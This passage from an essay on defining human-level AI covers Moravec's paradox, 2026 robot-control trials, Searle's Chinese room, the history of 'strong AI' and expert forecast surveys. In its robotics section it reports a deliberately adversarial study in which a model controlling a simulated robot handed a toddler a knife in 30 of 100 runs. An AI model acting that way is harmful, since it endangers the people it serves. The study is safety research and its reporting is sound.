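
In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec said that Newell, Simon, McCarthy and their followers had made "a giant mistake" in thinking they could achieve full intelligence by skimming off part of it. Their own talents may have led them to think so. Many of the founders were mathematicians, and people who are proud of their proofs may judge minds by their ability to prove things. Simon, who studied organizations, wrote the early definition that included manual work, which fits this theory.

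Turing had a practical reason for leaving out physical abilities. In his 1948 report he considered building a machine with television cameras, microphones and wheels that would roam the countryside and learn for itself. He thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impracticable. He preferred to start with a brain more or less without a body, working in fields that need little contact with the outside world, such as games, mathematics and cryptography. Chess and proofs also suited the computers of the 1950s, which had no cameras, and it was easy to check whether a program had succeeded at them.

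Moravec's own explanation is that people overlook seeing and walking because everyone can do them. If so, a farmer or a shopkeeper would probably also have named chess as a sign of intelligence. The founders' talents and backgrounds may have influenced which intellectual tasks they chose, but they don't seem necessary to explain why physical skills got so little attention. Moravec and Brooks were not neutral either, since both built robots and concluded that robotics was the hard part.

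### Brooks's soda-can thief

Brooks proposed building intelligence in a different order, starting with complete, simple robots that worked in ordinary surroundings and then adding abilities one layer at a time. Each layer connects sensing to action. A new layer can briefly override an older one, but the older one keeps running. Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis holds that an intelligent system must get its knowledge from the physical world through sensors and express its goals through physical action.

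Brooks described a robot called Herbert that wandered around offices at MIT and stole empty soda cans from people's desks. It worked roughly like this:

1. Thirty infrared sensors helped it avoid obstacles as it moved.
2. A laser system looked for shapes like soda cans and turned the robot until its arm was in line with one.
3. The programs controlling the arm received no message about the can. They monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped, the arm began to search.
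4. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed.
5. Once the hand had closed, the arm pulled back.

The robot Herbert stored no plan, though it seemed to be carrying one out. Having no stored plan made it flexible. If someone put a can between its fingers, it took the can just as if it had found it on a desk.

When critics objected that his methods could never do some harder task, Brooks replied that an elephant can't play chess either, yet its intelligence is still worth studying. That is a good defense of his research, but an elephant would not meet any standard for human-level AI, and Brooks did hope to reach human level eventually. He admitted that both sides were relying on hope. Traditional researchers hoped to extend sophisticated reasoning from very simple worlds to messy ones, while he hoped to extend simple behavior in a messy world to sophisticated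 tasks. He had not yet worked out how to make more than about a dozen behaviors cooperate.

Brooks also wrote that typed input and output were "no longer of interest". Some of the best robot controllers of 2026 are language models, which learned mostly from text and images before anyone connected them to a robot. This is strong evidence against his view that researchers had to start with physical robots and work upward.

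### Is the paradox a selection effect?

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. To do so, someone would have to collect a sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. He thinks AI researchers overlook tasks that are easy for both or hard for both because they find them uninteresting.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
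| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Identifying hit songs; predicting stock prices |

Suppose there were 100 tasks of each of four kinds: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Knowing how hard a task was for people wouldn't help you guess how hard it was for machines. But someone who thought only of soccer, which is easier for people, and web search, which is easier for machines, would see a perfect inverse relationship. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* similarly argues that we forget the cases that match our expectations, such as single-digit arithmetic, which is easy for people and computers alike.

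This is a good objection to the popular version of the paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. Moravec's original claim was narrower. He compared adult performance on intelligence tests with a one-year-old's perception and movement, and listing other tasks wouldn't make that comparison false.

The objection also matters less for human-level AI than for AI in general. A machine can match people without picking hit songs, because people can't do that reliably either. But it must be able to do what nearly everyone finds easy, so machines fall short of human level as long as any everyday task is too hard for them, however many others they can do easily.

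Narayanan has a stronger case when he says that the paradox can't predict which abilities will come next. Computer vision used to be a standard example of a task that was easy for people and hard for machines. Then object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, thanks to ideas that researchers had largely worked out before *Mind Children* appeared. He warns that a breakthrough in robotics could come just as suddenly, and that the paradox gives people false comfort about that possibility.

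He also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines outside closed domains such as chess. AI has recently proved famous conjectures, which shows that it can reason far beyond board games. But these proofs partly fit his suggestion that machines do best where they can get quick, accurate feedback, because a computer can check a proof but can't check whether a legal argument is wise.

### Robots in 2026

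Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on November 10, 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable model for controlling robots. In trials on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers. A separate model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that Google did not disclose the number or length of the trials or the pace of the line.

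The number of trials matters. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could be as low as about 80 per cent, while 960 in 1,000 would put it between about 95 and 97. The definition of an attempt matters too. If the robot handles each bracket correctly 96 per cent of the time, it will fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two times in three. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes the head of the robot's maker as saying that the model improved considerably after a few weeks of extra training. By comparison, a new employee could probably learn to sort brackets in a morning.

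The model's other results are uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 93 per cent of attempts at closing a toolbox lid and 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, while an earlier model scored 0 on both. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, an earlier version succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 per cent at screwing one in, although most adults would consider the two jobs about equally easy.

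Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of general-purpose language models not built for robots. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten attempts in scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

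| Model | Successes in 100 attempts | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt, without moving a package on the way. Astra also succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. But in 90 attempts at the dishwasher task, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. These trials took place in a simulator, so they are only indirect evidence about real kitchens.

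In an October 2026 comparison, language models beat specialized robot programs at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a model that recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When someone told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands, so it evidently had the necessary control but had not found the right grip on its own.

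Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested Claude models on six everyday situations, both as written descriptions and as simulations in which the models controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in response to the descriptions, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The comparison between descriptions and simulations is still unusually direct, because the models and situations stayed the same.

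Progress is also fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, and then to 43 per cent in three months. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has some interest in the subject seeming urgent, but it used the same measure for both periods. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, but robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

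### Simple questions about pictures

Perception can still be a problem for a machine without a body. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, Google's set of simple everyday questions. Extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with text. This resembles Moravec's claim that perception is separate from reasoning and harder.

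Narayanan's objection also applies to the exam, because its makers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. They looked for tasks that were easy for people and hard for machines, so the exam can't show how common such tasks are. The number of questions that involve pictures also affects how surprising the 73 per cent is. The best models made few mistakes of any kind on a single try.

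### What remains of the paradox

Simon's list of eyes, hands and legs is a useful way to describe where machines still fall short. Machines can recognize most objects, but they still misread some pictures that almost anyone would interpret correctly. Walking to a goal was the most reliable skill in the humanoid trial. Hands are the furthest behind, especially when a task involves cloth or an awkward grip.

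This order doesn't fit the evolutionary explanation very well. Eyes are far older than primate hands, so vision should have been harder for machines than handling objects, but machines became good at recognizing objects first. The supply of examples may explain more. The internet contains enormous numbers of words and pictures, but very little about how hard to squeeze a wet plate. If the lack of examples is the main obstacle, robots could improve quickly once companies have recorded enough of their work.

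The paradox still gives a good reason not to infer physical skill from success in conversation or mathematics. It is a worse guide to what a definition should include, because the list of hard abilities keeps changing. A definition built around the hardest abilities would have emphasized recognizing objects in 1988 and would emphasize folding and loading laundry in 2026. Simon's and Nilsson's standards don't need revising as the list changes, because they include physical work as something people do, whether or not it is hard for machines.

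## Whether a human-level machine must have a mind

A robot that could keep accounts, prove theorems and fold laundry might meet every work-based standard for human-level AI without understanding anything it was doing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program, however good, is never enough to give a machine understanding. He also introduced the term "strong AI", which many people now use to mean human-level AI.

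### Strong and weak AI in Searle's sense

Searle distinguished two views of what computers contribute to the study of the mind. According to weak AI, a computer is a powerful tool that helps psychologists test their theories more precisely. Searle had no objection to this view. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program "really is a mind". On this view, the computer literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them.

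Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI concerns whether a machine has a mind, not how capable it is. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about very short stories. In one story of this kind, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this, because it had information about what usually happens in restaurants. Anyone who claimed that the program literally understood the story was defending strong AI, even if the program could do nothing else. Someone who expected machines to do every human job without understanding any of it would reject strong AI.

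Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines. He thought an artificial machine could also have a mind if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that a program could supply those powers.

### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back in response to others, recognizing them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, he is receiving stories and questions and handing back answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he still doesn't understand Chinese.

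The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows, so a critic has to reject one of the premises.

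In 1984 Searle gave a more general version of his argument. Programs deal only with the form of symbols, minds have thoughts with meaning, and form alone is not enough for meaning, so no program is enough by itself for a mind. The philosopher David Chalmers answered with a parody in which recipes are only form, cakes are crumbly, and form alone is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. He meant that a running program is a physical process, which can have properties that a printed program lacks. Searle had already argued in 1980 that these physical properties can't help, because the same program could run on a system of water pipes, or on stones and toilet paper. He thought it obvious that such systems understood nothing, and someone who doesn't find it obvious has little reason to accept his argument.

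### Is the person in the room the right place to look?

In the systems reply, many critics grant that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese but argue that the whole system does. The system also includes the rules, the stock of symbols and the scratch paper, so the person is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer.

Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbols meant "hamburger".

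Ned Block and David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, reply that this would be more like having two minds in one head. If someone asked in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would come from the program and might describe a person quite unlike Searle. His failure to understand them would not show that nobody did. Copeland makes a similar point about catching a cricket ball, which depends on parts of the brain solving equations that the catcher may be unable to solve.

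The systems reply shows that the first premise must be stated more carefully. A defender of strong AI can claim that running the program creates understanding without claiming that the person or processor running it understands. Searle's thought experiment doesn't rule this out. But he complained that his critics' only reason for believing in a second mind was that the answers were good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. The reply keeps the Chinese room from being a proof against strong AI, but it gives no independent reason to believe strong AI.

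### Putting the computer in a robot

According to the robot reply, the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese because it is cut off from the things the words refer to. People learn what "hamburger" means by seeing and eating hamburgers, so a computer might learn it too if it controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs.

Searle pointed out that anyone who says the computer needs a robot body already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined doing the computer's job inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and the symbols still mean nothing to him.

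Jerry Fodor objected that a man passing symbols around inside a robot might be the wrong kind of connection between the symbols and the world, so its failure wouldn't show that every connection would fail. He admitted that nobody knew which kind would work. Fodor seems right, but his objection doesn't save strong AI as Searle defined it, because he agreed that the program alone was not enough. A robot with an ordinary computer and a suitable program might still understand what it says, so this concession matters very little to roboticists.

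### Does fluent conversation change anything?

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed Searle's Chinese room because it assumed a program that could pass the Turing test in Chinese, which he considered science fiction. Language models have since passed short versions of the test, so this is no longer a good reason to ignore the argument. But their success doesn't refute Searle, because his argument already assumed that the program's answers would be perfect.

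We can't settle the matter by asking the models. Cole asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it understood English words, and it answered yes. When he asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it also answered yes, adding that it lacked genuine comprehension. It was trained on a great deal of human writing, which contains both opinions.

Language models also work very differently from Schank's program. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the room understood nothing, but thought networks resembling the brain might do better. Searle had already considered a program that simulated every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He compared it to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't leave anyone wet, and thought it would simulate the wrong thing.

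Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to every input just as the original cells did. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, you would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now, but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. The example shows how hard it would be for anyone, perhaps including you, to find out whether Searle was right, though it doesn't show that he was wrong.

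### A machine that does the job without understanding it

Searle's argument doesn't affect definitions of human-level AI that are based on ability. The answers from his room are as good as a native speaker's, so the argument can't show that a machine without understanding would perform any worse. He wrote that a system could have "human capacities in some realm without having any intentionality at all", where intentionality means that a thought is about something. His example was his desk adding machine, which calculates but has no thoughts about numbers.

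The person in Searle's Chinese room could win Turing's imitation game in Chinese. Minsky's formula depends only on whether a task would require intelligence in a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* remarks that such definitions "duck the question" of whether the same behavior shows real intelligence in a machine. Leaving that question open is a fault in a theory of mind, but an advantage for measuring progress.

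The machine could pass Nilsson's employment test as well. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook, answers Searle's rainstorm example with the example of addition. Most people are comfortable saying that a computer simulation of addition *is* addition. It is hard to say whether understanding is more like addition or a rainstorm, but payroll work is clearly like addition, because a machine that pays everyone the right amount has done the payroll even if it has no idea what money is.

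The computer scientist David Gelernter, whom Nilsson quotes, thinks it "hugely unlikely" that anyone will build a conscious mind out of software, but is sure that an unconscious simulated intelligence is possible.

Newell and Simon's definition of general intelligent action requires behavior that suits the system's own ends. Searle would presumably deny that a programmed machine has ends of its own, so the definition needs a small adjustment. We could instead judge the machine by the ends its users give it.

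A few jobs may also depend on what clients believe about the machine. Some couples might refuse even good advice from a marriage counselor they believed had never understood a marriage. If clients decide what is acceptable, the machine would fail with those couples because of their opinion of it. The same machine could succeed with couples who thought it had a mind.

People often predict that a machine's lack of understanding will eventually cause mistakes. The Chinese room provides no evidence for this prediction, but it may be true of particular machines, and researchers can test it by looking for the mistakes.

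### How "strong AI" came to mean human-level AI

The later meaning was in print by 2005, but Searle's meaning survived alongside it.

- 1980: Searle uses "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind.
- 2003: The second edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook uses it for the hypothesis that machines that act intelligently are actually thinking.
- 2005: Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, uses it for machine intelligence at the human level and beyond. His publisher's note to *The Singularity Is Nearer* lists the 2005 book among those that predicted human-level computers by 2029.
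- 2010: Nilsson's history of the field uses it for the kind of AI that "attempts to mechanize human-level intelligence".
- 2013: Ljunglöf (2013), in *Philosophy of AI*, slides for a course using Russell and Norvig's book, explains it as "being intelligent" rather than acting intelligently.
- 2019: Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University define it as a system that can do everything a human can do.
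- 2020: Slides from the University of Auckland combine the two meanings, describing strong AI as the view that a computer could become self-aware and behave intelligently. In the same year, the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook notes that the term's meaning has shifted toward human-level or general AI.

The meaning of "weak AI" had also changed by 2003. For Searle, it meant using computers as tools to study the mind. Russell and Norvig used it for the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent.

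### Why the meaning changed

"Strong" and "weak" sound like degrees of ability, so a reader who hasn't seen Searle's paper could easily guess that strong AI is the more capable kind. The Simon Fraser notes fit this explanation well, because they define weak AI as a system that can do *something* as well as a human or better. They show that people understand the words this way, but not that the change in meaning began this way.

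Most AI researchers also had little use for Searle's meaning. Russell and Norvig wrote that researchers didn't care whether people called their programs real or simulated intelligence, as long as the programs worked. Ljunglöf quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether machines can think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. Nilsson, meanwhile, wanted a name for the field's original ambition. He complained that researchers worried about their respectability were concentrating on aids to human thought, which he called weak AI. His complaint is good evidence of why he found the term useful, though other writers may have had different reasons.

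Anyone who rejects Searle's argument may see no need for separate terms for human-level ability and having a mind. Kurzweil wrote in 2002 that if a system displayed the apparent capacity to understand Chinese, "it would have to, indeed, understand Chinese." On that view, a machine that matched people in every ability would also have a mind, so "strong AI" could describe both. We don't know whether this view led Kurzweil to choose the term.

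### "Strong AI will arrive by 2040"

In the later sense, this sentence is a prediction that by 2040 a machine will match people across the range of human abilities. Scores on the Remote Labor Index and trials of household robots are evidence for or against it.

In Searle's sense, strong AI is a thesis, so it can't have an arrival date. The closest prediction is that by 2040 some computer will have a mind because of the program it runs. No test score could convince Searle of that. He agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but only until we learned that a program explained its behavior. To assess this prediction, we would need to know what understanding is and what produces it.

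The two predictions can come apart in either direction. Suppose that only one of these machines exists in 2040:

| Machine | Later sense | Searle's sense |
|---|---|---|
| It does every human job but understands nothing | True | False |
| Its program makes it understand restaurant stories, and it can do nothing else | False | True |
| It does every human job and has a mind, but only because its builders copied the brain's chemistry | True | False |

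Someone convinced by Searle could consistently give the first prediction a 90 per cent chance and the second no chance. Someone who thought Schank's program really understood its stories would say the second came true in the 1970s.

### Current usage

Philosophers still use Searle's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, updated since his death in 2025, defines strong AI as the view that suitably programmed computers can understand language and have other mental abilities. As of March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* gives "strong AI" as another name for AGI, but notes that some academics reserve the term for conscious machines.

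Explanations for general readers often mix the question of what a machine can do with the question of whether it has a mind. IBM's *What is strong AI?* requires strong AI to perform a variety of tasks equally well, then presents the Chinese room, which is not about how many tasks a machine can perform. Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* is more careful and treats narrow and general AI separately from the philosophical debate about weak and strong AI. The EA Forum's *Artificial intelligence* calls "strong AI" a "multiply ambiguous expression" that can mean AGI, human-level AI or even superintelligence.

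Brockman and Huang both used the term "AGI" in their September 2026 announcements. The term has many definitions, but OpenAI's charter defines it by the work a system can do, so people can check whether Astra qualifies without first deciding whether it has a mind.

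## Early definitions in today's forecast questions

Anyone who asks experts when human-level AI will arrive has to define it in a sentence or two. The wordings used since 1972 show which early definitions are still in use. Some writers name or cite an earlier definition, so the source is documented. Others use wording that only resembles an early definition, which is weak evidence of borrowing because two people could easily think of "able to do people's jobs" independently.

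### A poll with no definition

The earliest known survey is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Michie reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Respondents estimated when there would be a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", a phrase Michie's article does not define. Of the respondents, 27 per cent expected such a system within 20 years and 42 per cent expected it to take more than 50. Muehlhauser puts another 32 per cent between these two groups. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

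Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of these predictions had not yet been shown wrong. Another third expired in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. A respondent who had fluent conversation in mind could claim to have been about right, while one who had an adult's job in mind was plainly too early. The poll's question did not specify either meaning, so nobody can score the answers properly.

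Michie gave a more exact standard in the same article, but the poll did not use it. He listed seven things that even a laboratory model of an intelligent system should do, including making plans, recovering when they fail, coping with messy surroundings and learning from its record. By this standard, the computer that guided Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back earned a significant mark on only one item. Michie thought that going down to the tobacconist and back was a much harder mission, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. His example is very close to McCarthy's common-sense informatic situation, and Michie cited McCarthy's work with Patrick Hayes on how a robot should reason about actions.

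### From the Turing test to most professions

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. Passing the Turing test was one of several milestones that respondents were asked about separately. Others included doing a third-grade pupil's schoolwork and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The median respondent gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040.

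Alexander Kruel, a blogger who sent questions to AI researchers, asked Nilsson in 2011 when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. Nilsson referred him to the employment test and changed the question to when AI could do around 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people. He gave a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. With the 80 per cent figure, he set the pass mark that he had left vague in 2005.

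*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that used a similar standard. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a one in two chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

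This criterion is based on employment and has some of the same gaps as Nilsson's. "Most professions" could mean more than half the professions on a list or enough professions to cover more than half of all workers. Read literally, "a typical human" also sets a very low standard for skilled work. A typical human can't remove an appendix, so a machine that can't either would match a typical human at that task. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of each profession.

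The wording looks like Nilsson's, but that doesn't show it came from him. There is better evidence that he influenced MIRI, where Muehlhauser quoted him on the employment test and wrote that it "will do for now" as a working definition of AGI.

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, criticized Müller and Bostrom's sample in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the field's 100 most cited authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and people who work on building it may well be unusually optimistic.

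### Every task, or every occupation

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, tried to reach a more representative group. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They kept the name HLMI but changed its definition, so that it is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...".

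Grace and colleagues state that they based this definition on Müller and Bostrom's and acknowledge that theirs is more demanding. They changed "most" to "every", "at least as well" to "better", and professions to tasks. Other things being equal, they expected the older, easier definition to produce earlier dates. It did, as their own respondents gave a later date, with even odds of HLMI in 45 years, or by 2061. But the two surveys also had very different samples, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the wording.

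They asked a smaller group about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when machines can be built to do any occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers". This closely resembles Nilsson's test. Like his test, it depends on whether machines *could* do each job, and it requires all occupations rather than a fraction of them.

The researchers repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,714 answered questions about HLMI and 774 answered questions about FAOL.

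| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Some of the 2023 forecasts are already out of date. Respondents gave AI even odds of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, within 27 years. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came three years after the survey. In July 2025 Katja Grace wrote, in a comment on AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". But the April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

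### Why occupations come seventy years after tasks

A job consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The forecast dates for the two should be close, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. A difference in expertise is unlikely to explain this, because both groups of respondents came from the same survey. The gap is therefore the clearest evidence that experts respond differently to "tasks" and "occupations".

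Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but one of several possibilities they suggest is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The HLMI forecast reaches 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047, so it should be near 30 per cent in 2037, when the FAOL forecast is only 10 per cent. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to expect it to prevent about two thirds of the cases in which machines would otherwise reach human level by 2037.

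People may also think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". However, few respondents chose manual trades when asked, before the FAOL question, to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare practitioners, who do some physical work, came third with 56, followed by management.

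Respondents may instead have confused being *able* to automate work with actually automating it. The question included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", but that is easy to forget when a question is about the automation of labor. Even specialists can make this mistake. The April 2026 review says that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's wording.

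The order of the questions may matter too. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. The 2016 results show how much difference a familiar job can make. They are in years from 2016 and grouped by where respondents studied as undergraduates.

| Region | Every task (HLMI) | AI researcher | Every occupation (FAOL) |
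|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 | 109 | 104 |
| North America | 74 | 124 | 169 |

Both groups expected machines to take at least 50 years longer to do an AI researcher's job than to do every task, although "every task" includes the tasks in that job. Those who had studied in Asia also expected machines to be able to do every occupation five years before they could do AI research. This is impossible, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

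All the respondents were AI researchers, so they knew that their job includes choosing a problem and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. But the word "task" may have made them think of something smaller, like an item on a benchmark. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) provide some support for this in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In 2018 they asked people at three AI conferences about all the tasks that humans are paid to do, and the median respondent thought that 21.5 per cent could feasibly be automated already. Seven years later, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The figures cover different kinds of work, but a whole project is clearly much harder to automate than many of the tasks within it.

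Some of the gap may come from how the questions are asked rather than from the definitions. In 2023 half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would reach a certain probability, and the other half gave its probability by a certain year. Although the two questions ask for the same information, answers to the first put even odds 17 years away, and answers to the second put them 34 years away. Switching from tasks to occupations had a larger effect, raising the wait from 24 years to 93. Researchers could test whether the four occupations used as examples contribute to the gap by asking about them before asking about HLMI. If the HLMI date then moved much closer to the FAOL date, the examples would be responsible for much of the gap.

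### Newer surveys of work

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a measure very similar to Nilsson's fraction, but counted paid tasks instead of jobs. Their median respondent gave even odds that AI would be able to automate 90 per cent of current human tasks in 25 years, and 99 per cent in 50. This forecast allowed as much time to go from 90 to 99 per cent as to reach 90, which shows how much a forecast can depend on whether the question is worded with "most" or "all".

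The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. In the summer of 2025 it asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that compares technologies by their effect on society, and it repeated the question the following spring. Panelists could answer without a definition of human-level AI. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts who answered both times raised their average rating slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. A rating of 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity.

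In April and May 2026 the institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

This definition specifies a level of skill, a share of each job and a date for the comparison, all of which Nilsson left open. The machine is compared with people's performance in 2025. The definition also excludes physical work, which made up much of Nilsson's sample. The post is not fully consistent, because a footnote describes the same milestone as beating "the top human performance", a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

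The panelists were also partly forecasting one another's opinions, because the question asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. The median expert put this at 80 per cent and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also said 80 per cent, but expected it in 2047. The experts' two answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), so it would be wrong to report that experts give even odds of AGI by then.

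The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events. Two of its best-known questions are about when someone will announce a general AI system, and both use a list of achievements instead of a definition.

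| Kind of ability | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the $25,000 Loebner Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | At least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
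| Mathematics or programming | A score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | At least 90% on interview-level problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions |

The two questions also compare machines with different people. The easier one lists tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily do, while the harder one, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, lists tasks that "at least some humans" can do.

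The easier question requires a single unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report on its progress in the Atari game. This excludes a collection of specialist programs, as Newell's call for a single system did in 1972. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports business professor Ethan Mollick's view that three of the four easier conditions had been met by February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But these are three different models, and the question requires one system to meet all four conditions.

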